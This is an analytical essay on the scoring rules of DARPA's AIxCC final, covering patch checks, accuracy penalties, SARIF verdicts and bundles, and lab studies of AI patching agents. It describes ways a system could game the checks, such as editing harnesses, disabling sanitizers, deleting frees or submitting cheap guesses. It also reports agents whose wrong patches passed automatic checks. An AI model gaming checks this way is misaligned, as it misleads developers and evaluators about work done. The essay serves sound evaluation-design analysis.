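| Every variant PoV for at least one vulnerability stops crashing the program | After the deadline | Inaccurate |

Functional tests check that a program still does its ordinary work. The organisers could use the project's own tests and add others they had written for the challenge.

A patch could change only C or Java source code, depending on the challenge, and it could not alter the harness or the tests. Otherwise a system could have edited the harness for `read_name` to ignore every message longer than 17 bytes, which would have stopped all the PoVs from working without making the program's users any safer.

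The organisers tested each patch alone on the original code, so they did not check whether a system's patches worked together. Two patches that rewrote the same line could both score, even though a developer would have to merge them by hand.

DARPA gave two reasons for making a failed functional test neutral. Developers routinely revise a patch after automatic tests reject it, so a first failure is normal. Some challenges also came without a standard way to run the tests, so submitting a patch might be the only way to find out whether it passed.

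Systems could therefore retry failed patches without losing accuracy. For example, a system could delete a faulty function, see the tests fail, and restore the code piece by piece until they passed. The resulting patch might still break something the tests did not cover. Systems could not use the server to check whether a patch fixed the flaw, because the organisers ran the PoVs only after the deadline.

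### Inputs from other systems

A patch had to stop the whole group of inputs for a vulnerability, but each system had only the inputs it had found itself. Testing a patch against those inputs is a weak check, because the system has usually revised the patch until it stops them. For example, if a system's fuzzer found only names longer than 100 bytes, the system could accept a partial patch that rejects only those names as a complete fix.

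A patch in the wrong place can also look complete. If all of a system's PoVs reach `read_name` through the login code, the system may add the missing check to the login code. An input that reaches `read_name` by editing a user's profile would still crash the program.

In Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup*, a blog post from the time of the rehearsals, the company expected the new rule to favour patches that address the cause of a flaw over patches that filter out one crashing input. (Buttercup is the company's system.)

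Before submitting a patch, most finalists tested it against several inputs. According to Zhang and colleagues, the winning system used a single PoV while it was writing a patch, which kept each attempt fast, and then tested the patch against all the PoVs it had. Shellphish's system also fuzzed the patched program for five minutes to find crashing inputs that nobody had submitted yet. Lacrosse used only one PoV throughout.

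The strength of the official test depended on how many different inputs the organisers had collected. In DARPA's worked example, system C could have passed with a patch for vulnerability 4 that blocked only C's own input. Such narrow patches were most likely to pass for real flaws, for which the organisers usually had no inputs of their own.

The rule could also reject a good patch. If the organisers mistakenly grouped inputs for two different flaws, a correct fix for either flaw would stop only some of the crashes, so the patch would earn no points and count as inaccurate.

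### Why the final accepted patches without proof

In the semifinal, a system could submit a patch only for a vulnerability it had already proved, because every patch had to include the identifier that the server issued for each proved vulnerability. The organisers then tested the patch against a single proof of vulnerability and a set of functional tests, some of them private. DARPA multiplied two scores, each either 0 or 1, so a patch that failed even one functional test scored zero.

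The server reported whether a patch had applied and built, but not whether it had fixed the flaw or broken something else. A patch that scored 0 counted as inaccurate, even if it failed only a private test that the system had never seen. DARPA withheld these tests because of overfitting, since a program that keeps generating patches until the known tests pass may produce one that works only for those tests.

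The identifiers prevented systems from patching suspicious-looking code at random. But Zhang and colleagues write that the identifiers also disadvantaged systems that were good at patching but weak at discovery. DARPA dropped the requirement for the final.

Finding a flaw and fixing it call for different skills. With the two curl flaws that no system could prove, a system might still have noticed the missing check in the code and added it. The organisers had their own inputs for these flaws, so a correct patch without proof could have earned up to 6 points.

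The change allowed guessing, which DARPA discouraged through the accuracy multiplier. But if a system correctly fixed a real flaw that nobody had triggered, the organisers had no PoV to confirm the fix. They counted the patch as inaccurate, even though a developer would have been glad to receive it.

Three finalists, Theori, FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse, built systems that could submit patches without proof. All three limited how many their systems could submit for each challenge.

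### The extra weight on repair

Both rounds rewarded repair more than discovery, but they did so with different formulas. Leaving out the diversity and accuracy multipliers, a team's semifinal score was

α × log₁₀(1 + *V* ÷ α) + β × *P*

where *V* is the number of vulnerabilities the system discovered and *P* the number it patched. The semifinal guide does not give the constants α and β. If α were 10, the first discovery would add 0.41 points, the tenth 0.22 and the twentieth 0.15. Every patch would add β, however many the system had already submitted. DARPA also used the number of scoring patches as the first tie-breaker.

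Like the diversity multiplier, the logarithm gave systems less reason to collect many easy flaws, and it did not require anyone to classify them. The final had no such discount, though a system needed three PoVs to earn as many points as one patch submitted at the same time.

DARPA's stated reason for the semifinal weighting was to make people more likely to adopt the systems after the competition.

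A patch is harder to check than a PoV, which can be checked by running the input again to see whether the program crashes. A patch can stop every known crash and pass every functional test but still be wrong. In the final, such a patch could earn five times as many points as the PoV, counting the bundle points.

### Forbidden fixes

Some patches can pass both kinds of test without repairing anything, so DARPA specifically banned several of them. One prevents a double release by deleting every call to `free`, C's function for releasing memory. The patched program may still pass a functional test, because the test checks the program's output and may finish long before memory runs out, but a server that runs for weeks could eventually crash.

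DARPA also banned patches that kept a sanitizer from detecting the error. For instance, a patch could tell the C compiler to leave the sanitizer's checks out of `read_name`. The overflow would still damage memory, but AddressSanitizer would no longer stop the program. Ordinary messages would work as before, so the functional tests would pass. The semifinal guide gave the example of disabling the Linux kernel's sanitizer checks.

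A third banned method was to run the faulty code in a separate process. If that process crashes, the main program keeps running and the harness may not register a crash. Engineers use separate processes to limit the damage from flaws they haven't found, but here the system would have found the flaw and left it in place.

For Java, DARPA prohibited adding or changing a SecurityManager, a component that can block operations throughout a program, such as opening files or running commands. A SecurityManager could stop an attack without changing the vulnerable code, and the functional tests would fail only if they needed a blocked operation.

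These bans would be hard to check automatically. A rule against deleting code, for example, would have rejected some correct patches. Zhang and colleagues list three planted flaws, in curl, systemd and commons-compress, that were backdoors (hidden ways into a program) and just needed to be deleted. Somebody had to judge whether the deleted code had a legitimate purpose.

### Wrong patches that passed

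A wrong patch can pass without using any of the forbidden methods. In a laboratory study, Zhang and colleagues tested two patching agents on the 63 planted vulnerabilities. One was MultiRetrieval, a simple agent from the winning team's system that searches the code and writes patches. The other was an August 2025 version of Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent.

The agents received a working PoV and the crash report for each vulnerability, so they did not have to find the vulnerabilities themselves. Each agent had three runs per vulnerability and could write up to three patches per run. The researchers built the patched programs, ran the organisers' PoVs and the functional tests, and had two experts review the patches that passed.

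| | MultiRetrieval | Claude Code |
|---|---:|---:|
| Passed all automatic checks | 57 | 53 |
| Wrong, according to the reviewers | 26 (46%) | 20 (38%) |
| Correct | 31 | 33 |

The numbers in the bottom row match the study's counts of solved vulnerabilities, so the table apparently counts vulnerabilities rather than patches. If so, automatic checks alone would have credited Claude Code with fixing 84% of the 63 vulnerabilities, when it had fixed 52%. For MultiRetrieval, the figures are 90% and 49%.

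The reviewers found five kinds of error:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong cause | In PDFBox, agents capped the number of repetitions in an endless loop. |
| Incomplete fix | In systemd, agents corrected code that called a faulty memory function, but not the function itself. |
| Changed behaviour | In commons-compress, a patch rewrote relative links in an archive as absolute paths, when it only needed to check where they led. |
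| New bug | In shadowsocks, an extra `break` statement made part of the encoding code unreachable. |
| Missing specialist knowledge | In Wireshark, patches confused the length that a packet gives for itself with a length that the program had verified. |

The commons-compress patch shows why such errors are easy to miss. It stops the attack, and the archive still unpacks. But an absolute path can break when a user moves the whole folder, while a relative link keeps working because it gives the file's location in relation to the link itself. A test that only unpacks an archive and reads the files would not reveal the difference.

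These results make it likely that some patches credited in the final were also wrong, because the final relied on the same basic checks of building, crashing inputs and functional tests. The number cannot be determined from them. The final also used inputs from other teams, which could have exposed the systemd patch if one had reached the faulty function by another route. Those inputs could not have exposed the rewritten links, because no crash was involved. The organisers also reviewed patches after the round and may have caught some errors then.

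The agents also faced no penalty for a wrong patch, whereas the finalists had a reason to discard doubtful ones. The finalists' systems correctly fixed 16 flaws that both agents failed to fix, including the faulty memory function in systemd.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 16–21% of the more accurate finalists' patches were wrong, but that range matches the share of the top two teams' patches that the competition counted as inaccurate. Inaccurate patches include duplicates and patches that did not build, so the range does not measure how many credited patches were wrong.

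### Stricter ways to test a patch

Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the build, the PoV and the functional tests. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on the winning team's patching agents, warns that a plausible patch may only suppress the symptom, for example by removing a critical function.

The most direct test of how much this matters is *PatchBench*, in which Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 11 agents, including the top three AIxCC finishers, 213 patching tasks in C and C++ projects. They first checked whether each patch stopped the original crashing input, then added more crashing inputs generated by fuzzing. Finally, they ran ordinary inputs and compared the results with those from a program containing a correct reference patch, and they ran the project's own tests.

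The three strongest agents on the benchmark passed more than 97% of the tasks when their patches were tested against one crashing input. They passed 75–82% when tested against several, and only about half with the checks on behaviour. Across all 11 agents, the single-input test inflated the success rate by a factor of 1.83 on average.

That factor probably overstates the problem for ordinary flaws. Shen and colleagues chose vulnerabilities whose correct fix lies outside the functions named in the crash report, which makes it easy to patch the wrong place. Still, cross-team testing in the final corresponds to the second step, and the checks on behaviour removed even more patches than the extra crashing inputs did.

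One of their examples, from the Ruby interpreter mruby, needs both steps. When a Ruby call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler is supposed to pack them into a list. Because of a wrong number in its code, the compiler sometimes failed to pack them when there were exactly 15. The part of mruby that runs the program still treated the first argument as a list and read memory that it should not have accessed.

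The developers corrected the number in the compiler. An agent instead added a check at the point of the crash to make sure the first argument was a list. This stopped the original PoV, but similar calls still crashed because they went through other code without the check. A second crashing input would expose that mistake.

The other mistake causes no crash. If the first argument is a list, it passes the agent's check, and mruby treats the list's contents as the full set of arguments. The program then continues with the wrong data. Only a comparison with the correct output, or a functional test that covers this case, would reveal the error.

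The AIxCC organisers could have made such comparisons for the planted flaws, but not for real ones that nobody had fixed yet. The inputs also have to be chosen well, because two good patches can behave differently. One patch for `read_name` might reject a long name while another shortens it to 16 bytes, so the two patched programs can be expected to agree only on names that fit.

Other methods do not rely on collected inputs. *SoK: Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025), a survey of the field, describes tools that rescan the patched code for the original flaw, and others that use a solver, a program that checks whether a condition can ever fail. For `read_name`, a solver could check that `len` never exceeds 16 when the program reaches `memcpy`, which would cover all 239 overlong lengths at once. But a patch that deleted the `memcpy` line would also satisfy the condition, so functional tests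 would still be needed.

Human review is still the usual fallback. In *DynaFix* (2025), a study of a program-repair system, two of the researchers independently compared every patch that passed the tests with the developer's fix. They accepted patches that solved the problem differently and discussed their disagreements.

Such reviews take a lot of work. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, checking Claude Code's patches by hand took one person-week, while generating them cost $119.53 in language-model fees.

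## The penalty for inaccurate submissions

DARPA used the accuracy multiplier to discourage systems from submitting many wrong patches, because these take far more work to review than to generate. OpenSSF, the foundation that advised on the challenges, said the multiplier was meant to stop systems from reporting large numbers of vulnerabilities without validating them. The semifinal and the final used very different formulas.

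### From a total to a ratio

In the semifinal, the multiplier depended on *n*, the number of inaccurate submissions a system had made in the whole competition:

accuracy multiplier = φ × σ((δ − *n*) ÷ μ)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), whose graph is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. As errors accumulate, the multiplier falls slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off near 0. The constant δ sets the number of errors at which it falls fastest, and μ sets how gradual the fall is. The constant φ scales the curve so that a system with no errors has a multiplier of 1.

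When DARPA published this formula in the 2023 draft, it said it would choose the constants before the competition. The semifinal guide from DARPA still gave no values, so the published rules do not show how severe the penalty was. With invented values of δ = 20 and μ = 5, it would have looked like this:

| Inaccurate submissions | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy multiplier | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

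Correct submissions did not offset wrong ones, so at the same accuracy rate, a system that submitted more lost a larger share of its score. For example, with these constants, a system with 18 correct submissions and 2 wrong ones keeps 99% of its score, while a system with 180 correct and 20 wrong keeps only 51%, even though both are right 90% of the time.

For the final, DARPA replaced the total with a ratio and calculated it separately for each challenge:

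accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

*r* = accurate submissions ÷ (accurate + inaccurate submissions)

If all the submissions in the example belonged to one challenge, both systems would have an *r* of 0.9 and a multiplier of 0.9999. DARPA used a ratio because the number of submissions that could score varied between challenges. An allowance of five errors, for instance, would be generous in a challenge with one flaw and strict in one with eight.

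A developer can use the ratio to judge how far to trust the next report from a system. The total number of wrong reports is a better guide to how much time they will waste, since 20 take about ten times as long to review as 2. A volunteer who maintains a project alone might care more about the total. But the ratio is fairer for comparing systems, because a system with many good findings could score higher by no longer submitting them if the penalty were based on the total.

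### What counted as an error

The ratio depends on which submissions count. Zhang and colleagues describe the principle as rewarding correct submissions, penalising wrong ones, and sparing those that are duplicates or only partly correct but still useful to developers. The final's guide applied it as follows:

| Submission | Accurate | Inaccurate | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoV | The one that scores for each vulnerability | Crash cannot be reproduced | Working duplicate, or a crash in the harness itself |
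| Patch | Selected for scoring | Does not apply or build, fixes no known vulnerability, breaks the patching rules, or loses out to another patch in the selection | Applies and builds but fails the functional tests |
| SARIF assessment | The last one sent, if correct | Wrong, or replaced by a later one | None |
| Bundle | Correct and not a duplicate | Wrong or a duplicate at the deadline | None |
| Any type | | | Badly formatted, or affected by a server error |

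Because duplicate PoVs were neutral, a system also could not submit hundreds of them to offset its wrong patches in the accuracy ratio. If duplicates had counted as accurate, Lacrosse's 1,200 PoVs for one vulnerability would have kept its multiplier above 0.9999 even with 100 wrong patches in the same challenge.

A correct bundle counted as a separate accurate submission, so a system that proved, patched and bundled one flaw had three accurate submissions. An error then lowered its accuracy less than it would have if the system had only proved the flaw.

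Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) points out that one team's PoVs could also lower a rival's accuracy by getting past the rival's patch. For example, a system with one PoV and one patch might score 8 points in total. If another team's input still crashes the patched program, that score falls to 1.88. The system loses the 6 points for the patch, and the multiplier removes only another 0.12.

### The price of one more guess

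In the final's formula, 1 − *r* is the share of counted submissions that are wrong. A system loses a fraction of its points for the challenge equal to that share raised to the fourth power. It loses 0.4% if a quarter are wrong, 6% if half are wrong, and 66% if nine-tenths are wrong.

Consider a hypothetical case, with scores calculated from the published formula. A system immediately submits a PoV, a patch and a correct bundle for one flaw, earning 12 points from three accurate submissions. It could also submit an untested patch for a suspected second flaw, for which it has no PoV. A correct patch would raise the score to 18, while a wrong one would lower it by 0.047, to 11.95.

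The guess pays on average if its chance of being right, *p*, satisfies

6 × *p* > 0.047 × (1 − *p*)

which means any chance above about 0.8%. The threshold changes if the system has already made errors in the challenge:

| Earlier inaccurate submissions | Score before the guess | Chance of being right needed for the guess to pay |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 11.95 | 4% |
| 3 | 11.25 | 8% |
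| 10 | 7.80 | 6% |
| 20 | 5.14 | 4% |

The threshold peaks at about 8% after four errors, then falls because the system has fewer points left to lose. In this example, submitting a patch with a one-in-ten chance of being right is therefore always worthwhile, although developers would have to reject nine out of ten such patches. Late guesses are less attractive because a patch is worth only 3 points at the deadline, but even then the threshold never rises above about 14%.

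A system that found many flaws could guess even more often with little penalty. If it proved, patched and bundled three flaws in the same challenge, it would have 36 points from nine accurate submissions, and its first error would lower that score by less than 0.004 points.

DARPA originally planned a harsher penalty. In March, the *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) used a multiplier of 1 − (1 − *r*)², with the error share squared instead of raised to the fourth power. The first error in the example would then have reduced the score by 0.75 points, and a guess would have needed an 11% chance of being right to break even. If the multiplier had been *r*, the first error would have reduced the score by 3 points and the threshold would have been 33%.

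According to Zhang and colleagues, the organisers chose a lenient curve to encourage teams to explore new techniques and still discourage spam. This suits a research competition, since a 33% threshold would have given teams reason to withhold many of the patches submitted without proof, which the final allowed for the first time. The lenient penalty also limited the harm when a correct fix for an untriggered flaw counted as inaccurate.

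But the guide also says that the multiplier should "counter any potential point value" a system might gain from inaccurate submissions. The formula does this for blind guesses, at least when the system already has points to lose, but not for informed guesses that are usually wrong. Even FuzzingBrain, the finalist with the lowest patch accuracy, got 23% of its counted patches right, well above the thresholds in the table.

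Some teams were more cautious than the formula required. In *Two-year Recap*, lkmidas (2025) recalls that the penalty for duplicate patches caused the finalist 42-b3yond-6ug "a whole lot of headaches". After the final rulings, which came after the third rehearsal, the team added two components to filter out duplicates. These components tested the patch for each suspected bug against the crashing inputs for the others. If two patches each stopped the crashes from the other's bug, the system treated them as duplicates and submitted only one.

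The team finished these components so close to the deadline that it had little time to test them. In the 12-point example, one duplicate patch would have lowered the score by 0.05 points and five would have lowered it by 1.83. A filter made sense for a system that produced many duplicates, but an occasional duplicate hardly justified a late change to a system that had to run unattended for days.

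FuzzingBrain waited until half the time had passed before submitting patches without a proof of vulnerability (PoV). By then a correct patch had lost 1.5 of its 6 points, far more than the penalty for one wrong patch in the example. The delay may still have been worthwhile, because it gave the system time to find a PoV and test the patch before submitting it.

### Guessing with nothing to lose

The multiplier only reduces points earned in the same challenge, so a system with no points there loses nothing by guessing. Suppose it has found no PoV but suspects one flaw and submits ten different untested patches for it. If all ten are wrong, its score stays at 0. If one is right, *r* is 0.1, the multiplier is 0.34 and the system earns about 2.1 points.

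Submitting more guesses raises the chance of a correct patch but lowers the score for it. One correct patch among a hundred would earn 0.24 points. If each guess independently has a 1% chance of fixing the flaw, the average score peaks at about 0.2 points with around 18 guesses, compared with 0.06 for a single guess. Even if a system could do this in all 48 scored challenges, it would gain less than 10 points in total, while the winning score was 392.8.

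Guesses that are more likely to be right earn more points on average. A system that submits one patch for each of ten suspected flaws, each patch with a 10% chance of being right, earns an average of 3.2 points. Its score can't fall below 0, so guessing is worthwhile whenever there is any chance of success.

Early guesses are risky because the system may find a flaw later. If it submits ten wrong patches and then proves, patches and bundles a flaw, the wrong patches reduce the 12 points for that work to 7.80, and the time deduction on the later submissions would lower the score further. Guessing is therefore safer once the system is unlikely to find anything else.

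Lacrosse submitted its patches without proof half an hour before the deadline. At that point in a six-hour challenge, a correct patch was worth 3.25 points, so ten guesses with one success would have earned about 1.1 points, compared with 2.1 at the start. The time multiplier reduced the value of the safest guesses, although DARPA had introduced it for a different reason.

### Other limits on guessing

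Systems received no feedback on whether a patch had fixed anything, which made it harder to guess efficiently. Suppose a system with no other points has ten candidate patches and the fifth is right. With full feedback, it could stop after the fifth and score 3.54 points. Without it, the system must either submit all ten and score 2.06 or stop at an arbitrary point and risk missing the right one.

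DARPA imposed the semifinal penalty partly to deter systems from using the scoring server as an oracle by repeatedly querying it for reliable answers. Withholding the answers is a stronger defence where possible, because a system then cannot gain information by accepting a few errors.

A random edit would also almost never succeed as a patch, because a patch has to build, keep the program working and stop every collected PoV. Language models do not edit at random, however. In `read_name`, a model could add the missing check of `len` against the buffer size without first causing a crash. For a mistake this familiar, the chance of success could easily be above 8%.

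The budgets were a weaker limit on submissions. A system's submissions stopped scoring once it had exhausted its cloud budget or its language-model budget. But patches were cheap to write. Claude Code's runs in the laboratory study cost about 63 cents each, so a team's language-model credits could have paid for almost 80,000 such runs. Five of the seven finalists used less than a quarter of their credits.

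Testing a patch took more resources than writing one, particularly for large projects such as Wireshark. A system could save resources by submitting patches it had not built, but any patch that failed to build counted as inaccurate. The budgets therefore limited how carefully a system could check its patches more than how many it could write.

### What a stricter penalty would cost

DARPA could have used a steeper curve or subtracted a fixed number of points for each error. The table compares these options for an untested patch worth 6 points. The first three columns of figures assume the same 12 points from three accurate submissions, and the last column assumes a system with no other points.

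| Penalty | Cost of first error | Chance needed, no earlier errors | Chance needed, ten earlier errors | Score from ten guesses, one right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Final: 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴ | 0.05 | 0.8% | 6% | 2.06 |
| March version: 1 − (1 − *r*)² | 0.75 | 11% | 7% | 1.14 |
| Plain ratio: *r* | 3.00 | 33% | 8% | 0.60 |
| 1 point per error | 1.00 | 14% | 14% | −3.00 |

A steeper curve does much more to discourage the first guess but makes little difference after ten errors. By then the system has lost much of its score, and a correct patch would partly restore the ratio. None of the three multipliers deters a system that has no points to lose.

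A fixed penalty has the same effect however many points a system has. DARPA could have set it to require any level of confidence. A penalty of 2 points per error would make a guess worthwhile only if it had more than a 25% chance of being right, and 6 points would raise that threshold to 50%. Exams with negative marking discourage guessing in the same way.

The disadvantage is that losses are unlimited. A malfunctioning system that submitted 400 wrong patches would lose 400 points, more than the winner earned in the entire final. DARPA could have prevented this by setting a minimum score of 0 for each challenge, but a system with no points would then again face no penalty for errors. Limiting the loss to, say, 5 points per challenge would be a compromise, although errors after the fifth would carry no penalty.

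Fixed penalties would also make classification mistakes more harmful to teams. Under the final's formula, a system lost very little for correctly fixing a flaw that nobody had triggered. With a 6-point penalty, a team could lose as much for such a patch as it would have earned if someone had found a PoV.

Another option is to calculate a single ratio for the whole competition, so that errors in an empty challenge reduce the points earned in others. Suppose a system has 120 points from 30 accurate submissions in ten challenges and then submits ten wrong patches in an eleventh. Under the final's rules, the wrong patches would not lower its score, but applying the plain ratio to the total would reduce it by 30 points.

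Pooling would not have worked well with the final's curve, because the same ten wrong patches would have lowered the score by less than half a point. If one of the ten had been right, the system would have gained 5.7 points instead of 2.1, because its good record in other challenges would have reduced the penalty for the nine errors. A pooled penalty therefore needs a steeper curve, which makes a failure in one challenge much more damaging. With the plain ratio, 30 wrong patches caused by a bug in one challenge would halve the system's score for the entire competition.

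The simplest improvement would probably have been to keep the existing multiplier and add a small deduction for each wrong patch submitted without a proof of vulnerability (PoV). If the deduction were half a point, a team that submitted ten wrong guesses and nothing else in a challenge would lose 5 points, and a first guess would need about an 8% chance of being right to be worth submitting. Teams could still experiment, and a system could avoid the deduction by finding a PoV before submitting the patch. Some correct fixes for untriggered flaws would also lose points, but only half a point each.

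## Claims without a test of their own: SARIF assessments and bundles

The organisers could run a PoV or a patch to see whether it worked. A SARIF assessment is only a true-or-false answer, so a system can get it right by guessing. A system can test only some of the links claimed in bundles.

### A verdict on a warning

If the organisers sent a SARIF report of a buffer overflow on the `memcpy` line of `read_name`, the system would answer "correct" or "incorrect" and give a written reason. DARPA rejected assessments with no reason, but the points depended only on the verdict, so a system could earn full credit for a correct verdict even if its explanation was wrong.

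The verdict covered only the error and location given in the report, so the warning about `msg[0]` is false even though the same function contains a real overflow.

A system can prove that a report is true by finding an input that triggers the error, but it can't prove a report false this way. A fuzzer that runs for hours without a crash on the suspect line may just not have found the right input. The organisers had a PoV for each valid report but kept it private.

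Every verdict on a report except the last counted as inaccurate, even if it was right, but the penalty for changing an answer was small. If a system corrected its verdict once and made no other submissions in the challenge, it would keep 94% of the value of its final answer.

### Guessing against the thirteen reports

The organisers sent out 13 reports in the final, 8 valid and 5 invalid. A system that flipped a coin for each one and answered immediately would have earned 6.5 points on average. Immediately answering "correct" every time would have earned 8 points, while answering "incorrect" every time would have earned 5.

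The table compares the first two of these strategies with the results Zhang and colleagues report for the seven finalists. All points exclude the accuracy multiplier.

| Team or strategy | Basis for the verdict | Right | Answered | Points |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Language model, with PoVs as a fallback | 10 | 13 | 9.7 |
| Shellphish | Language model | 9 | 13 | 8.5 |
| Always "correct" | None | 8 | 13 | 8.0 |
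| Coin flip (average) | None | 6.5 | 13 | 6.5 |
| FuzzingBrain | PoVs, with a language model as a fallback | 7 | 7 | 6.2 |
| Team Atlanta | PoVs | 6 | 8 | 6.0 |
| Theori | List of suspected bugs | At least 5 | 7 or 8 | 4.9 |
| Trail of Bits | PoVs | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Lacrosse | Language model | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

Five of the seven finalists earned fewer points from SARIF assessments than a coin flip would have on average. The accuracy multiplier did little to discourage guessing. For a system with 12 points from three accurate submissions, a wrong verdict took away 0.05 points and a right one added 1, so answering raised the expected score whenever the chance of being right was above about 4%. After ten errors in the same challenge, that threshold would still have been only 17%.

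### Three ways to decide

The systems built by Team Atlanta, which won the competition, and Trail of Bits answered only when a report matched a crash they had already produced. They could therefore never answer "incorrect", and could earn at most 8 points. FuzzingBrain's system also asked a language model about unmatched reports, but submitted the model's answer only when that answer was "correct".

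Matching a report to a crash also requires judgement. Team Atlanta's system matched PoVs to two of the invalid reports. Zhang and colleagues do not explain how, but a system could easily make this mistake if it compared only function names. An input that overflows the buffer in `read_name` would then seem to confirm the false warning about `msg[0]`.

Team Atlanta's system left five reports unanswered, three of which were invalid. Answering "incorrect" to all five at the deadline would have earned another 1.5 points, a trivial amount for a team that scored 392.8. Trail of Bits answered only one report, but its system's scoring also dropped off partway through the round, so caution was probably not the only reason.

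Shellphish, 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse relied on a language model, which could give either verdict. lkmidas writes that 42-b3yond-6ug's system first looked for the reported bug among those it had already found. If it found no match, it checked whether the code in the report was valid and reachable, and then used the model. But Zhang and colleagues, who worked from the submitted code, write that the system used the model first and turned to PoVs only when the model's verdict was uncertain.

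Theori's system compared each report with its own list of suspected bugs, most of which it had not proved. It answered "incorrect" if it found no match and changed the verdict if new evidence appeared. Under the rules, the system earned early points for rejecting false reports and lost little when it had to correct itself.

The best result, 10 out of 13, is weak evidence that the language model could judge the reports. Flipping a coin for each report would do at least as well about 5% of the time, and always answering "correct" would have scored 8. The comparison also depends on the mix of valid and invalid reports. If only one report in ten had been valid, a system that rejected everything would have been right 90% of the time.

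### The only submission that could score below zero

A wrong bundle lowered the accuracy multiplier, as other wrong submissions did, but it could also have a negative score of its own. lkmidas calls the bundle a "risky bonus submission".

A correct bundle earned half the combined value of its PoV and patch, plus a bonus for including the right SARIF report. The bonus was 3 points for a bundle with both a PoV and a patch, 2 with only a patch and 1 with only a PoV. If any pairing in a bundle was wrong, the bonus became 0 and the system lost the rest of the bundle's value.

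The largest possible loss was therefore half of 2 + 6, or 4 points. (Zhang and colleagues give the range of bundle scores as −7 to 7, but a loss of 7 would require the bonus to count against the system.)

If a system bundles a working PoV for the overflow in `read_name` with a working patch for an unrelated flaw, it loses 4 points. A correct bundle would earn 4, so the system should bundle a PoV and a patch only if it is more than 50% confident that they belong together.

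Now suppose the system has a PoV for the overflow, but its patch for the same flaw does not work. The patch is worth 0, so the bundle loses only 1 point, half the value of the PoV. Since a working patch would have made the bundle worth 4 points, bundling raises the expected score if the patch has more than a 20% chance of working.

The table gives the stakes for items submitted immediately, without the accuracy multiplier:

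| Decision | Change if right | Change if wrong | Confidence needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bundle a working PoV and a working patch | +4 | −4 | 50% |
| Bundle a PoV with a patch that may not work | +4 | −1 | 20% |
| Add a SARIF report to a correct PoV and patch bundle | +3 | −8 | 73% |
| Bundle a PoV and a SARIF report | +1 | 0 | Almost none |
| Bundle a working patch and a SARIF report | +2 | 0 | Almost none |

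The multiplier changes these thresholds only slightly. In the second row, for example, it raises the threshold from 20% to 21% if the system has submitted nothing else in the challenge.

Adding a report to a good bundle was the riskiest decision, because one wrong link turned a gain of 4 points into a loss of 4. At the deadline, PoVs and patches were worth half as much but the bonus kept its full value, so the confidence a team needed to justify adding a report fell to 57%.

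Systems could edit or delete bundles without penalty until the deadline, and DARPA scored only the bundles that remained. A system could therefore bundle a patch immediately and delete the bundle if the server reported that the patch had failed to build. The system could not learn before the deadline whether the patch would stop other teams' inputs.

DARPA scored at most one bundle per vulnerability and one per patch, so a system could not collect the bonus again by pairing the same patch with duplicate PoVs.

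### Penalties that fell on the wrong mistake

The organisers penalised wrong bundles for wasting a developer's time, but they gave the larger penalty to the mistake that wastes less of it. A team could lose up to 4 points for bundling a working PoV with a working patch for a different flaw, even though the developer still has two useful items and only needs to separate them. Bundling a PoV with a broken patch may persuade the developer that a known flaw has been fixed, yet the team would lose at most 1 point.

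The definition of a correct pairing may also have been too loose. DARPA required a patch in a bundle to stop the crash caused by its paired PoV, but did not repeat the other conditions a patch had to meet to score. A patch that deletes everything inside `read_name` scores 0 because it fails the functional tests, but it stops the crash. Under a literal reading of the bundle rules, the pairing would therefore be correct and earn half the value of the PoV, or 1 point. The organisers may have applied the rule more strictly, and they could also reject such a patch in their review after the round.

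DARPA could have closed this gap by requiring a bundled patch to pass every check and deducting a fixed 4 points for any wrong bundle. A system would then have needed to be at least 50% confident that a patch worked before bundling it.

### How the bundles turned out

Almost all the bundles were correct:

| Items in the bundle | Submitted | Correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| PoV and patch | 85 | 79 |
| PoV, patch and SARIF report | 10 | 10 |
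| PoV and SARIF report | 1 | 1 |
| Patch and SARIF report | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 99 | 91 |

Seven of the eight failures happened because the patch did not work, and the other happened because a system linked items that did not belong together.

The systems had little opportunity to make that mistake. They usually wrote a patch for a particular PoV and reran that PoV to check the patch, so they needed no further test to know which two items to bundle.

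Linking a patch that had no proof of vulnerability (PoV) took more work. If Theori's system later found a PoV for the flaw, it linked it to the patch, while FuzzingBrain's system did not. FuzzingBrain had five of the eight incorrect bundles, and its bundles for Java challenges scored −1.1 points in total.

Three teams, Shellphish, 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse, submitted no bundles that contained a SARIF report, even though 42-b3yond-6ug's system was the best at judging the reports. The ten correct bundles with all three items earned 30 points for their links to SARIF reports, nearly as much as the 36.3 points that all the teams together earned for their verdicts on the reports.

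### Paying for judgement and paying for proof

Across all teams, about three quarters of the SARIF verdicts and 92% of the bundles were right. This difference does not measure how much better the systems were at proof than at judgement. The teams all judged the same 13 reports, so one misleading report could cause several errors, and Team Atlanta alone submitted 36 of the 99 bundles. Systems also chose which items to bundle, and most chose pairs they had tested.

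The three bundles that paired a patch with a SARIF report come closest to an untested link, and only one of them was correct. Three bundles are too few to show how well the systems could link findings without a PoV.

The rules give clearer grounds for treating the two kinds of claim differently. Random bytes rarely crash a program in a repeatable way, so DARPA could award points for PoVs without rewarding luck much. A true-or-false verdict has only two possible answers, so a scheme that awards points for right answers but barely penalises wrong ones will reward guessing.

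DARPA limited the damage by making SARIF verdicts worth few points. They earned about 3% of all points before accuracy penalties, while bundles earned about a quarter. Much of the bundle score rewarded systems a second time for flaws they had both proved and patched. This made complete repairs more valuable, but it gave little evidence of whether a system could work out which findings belonged together.

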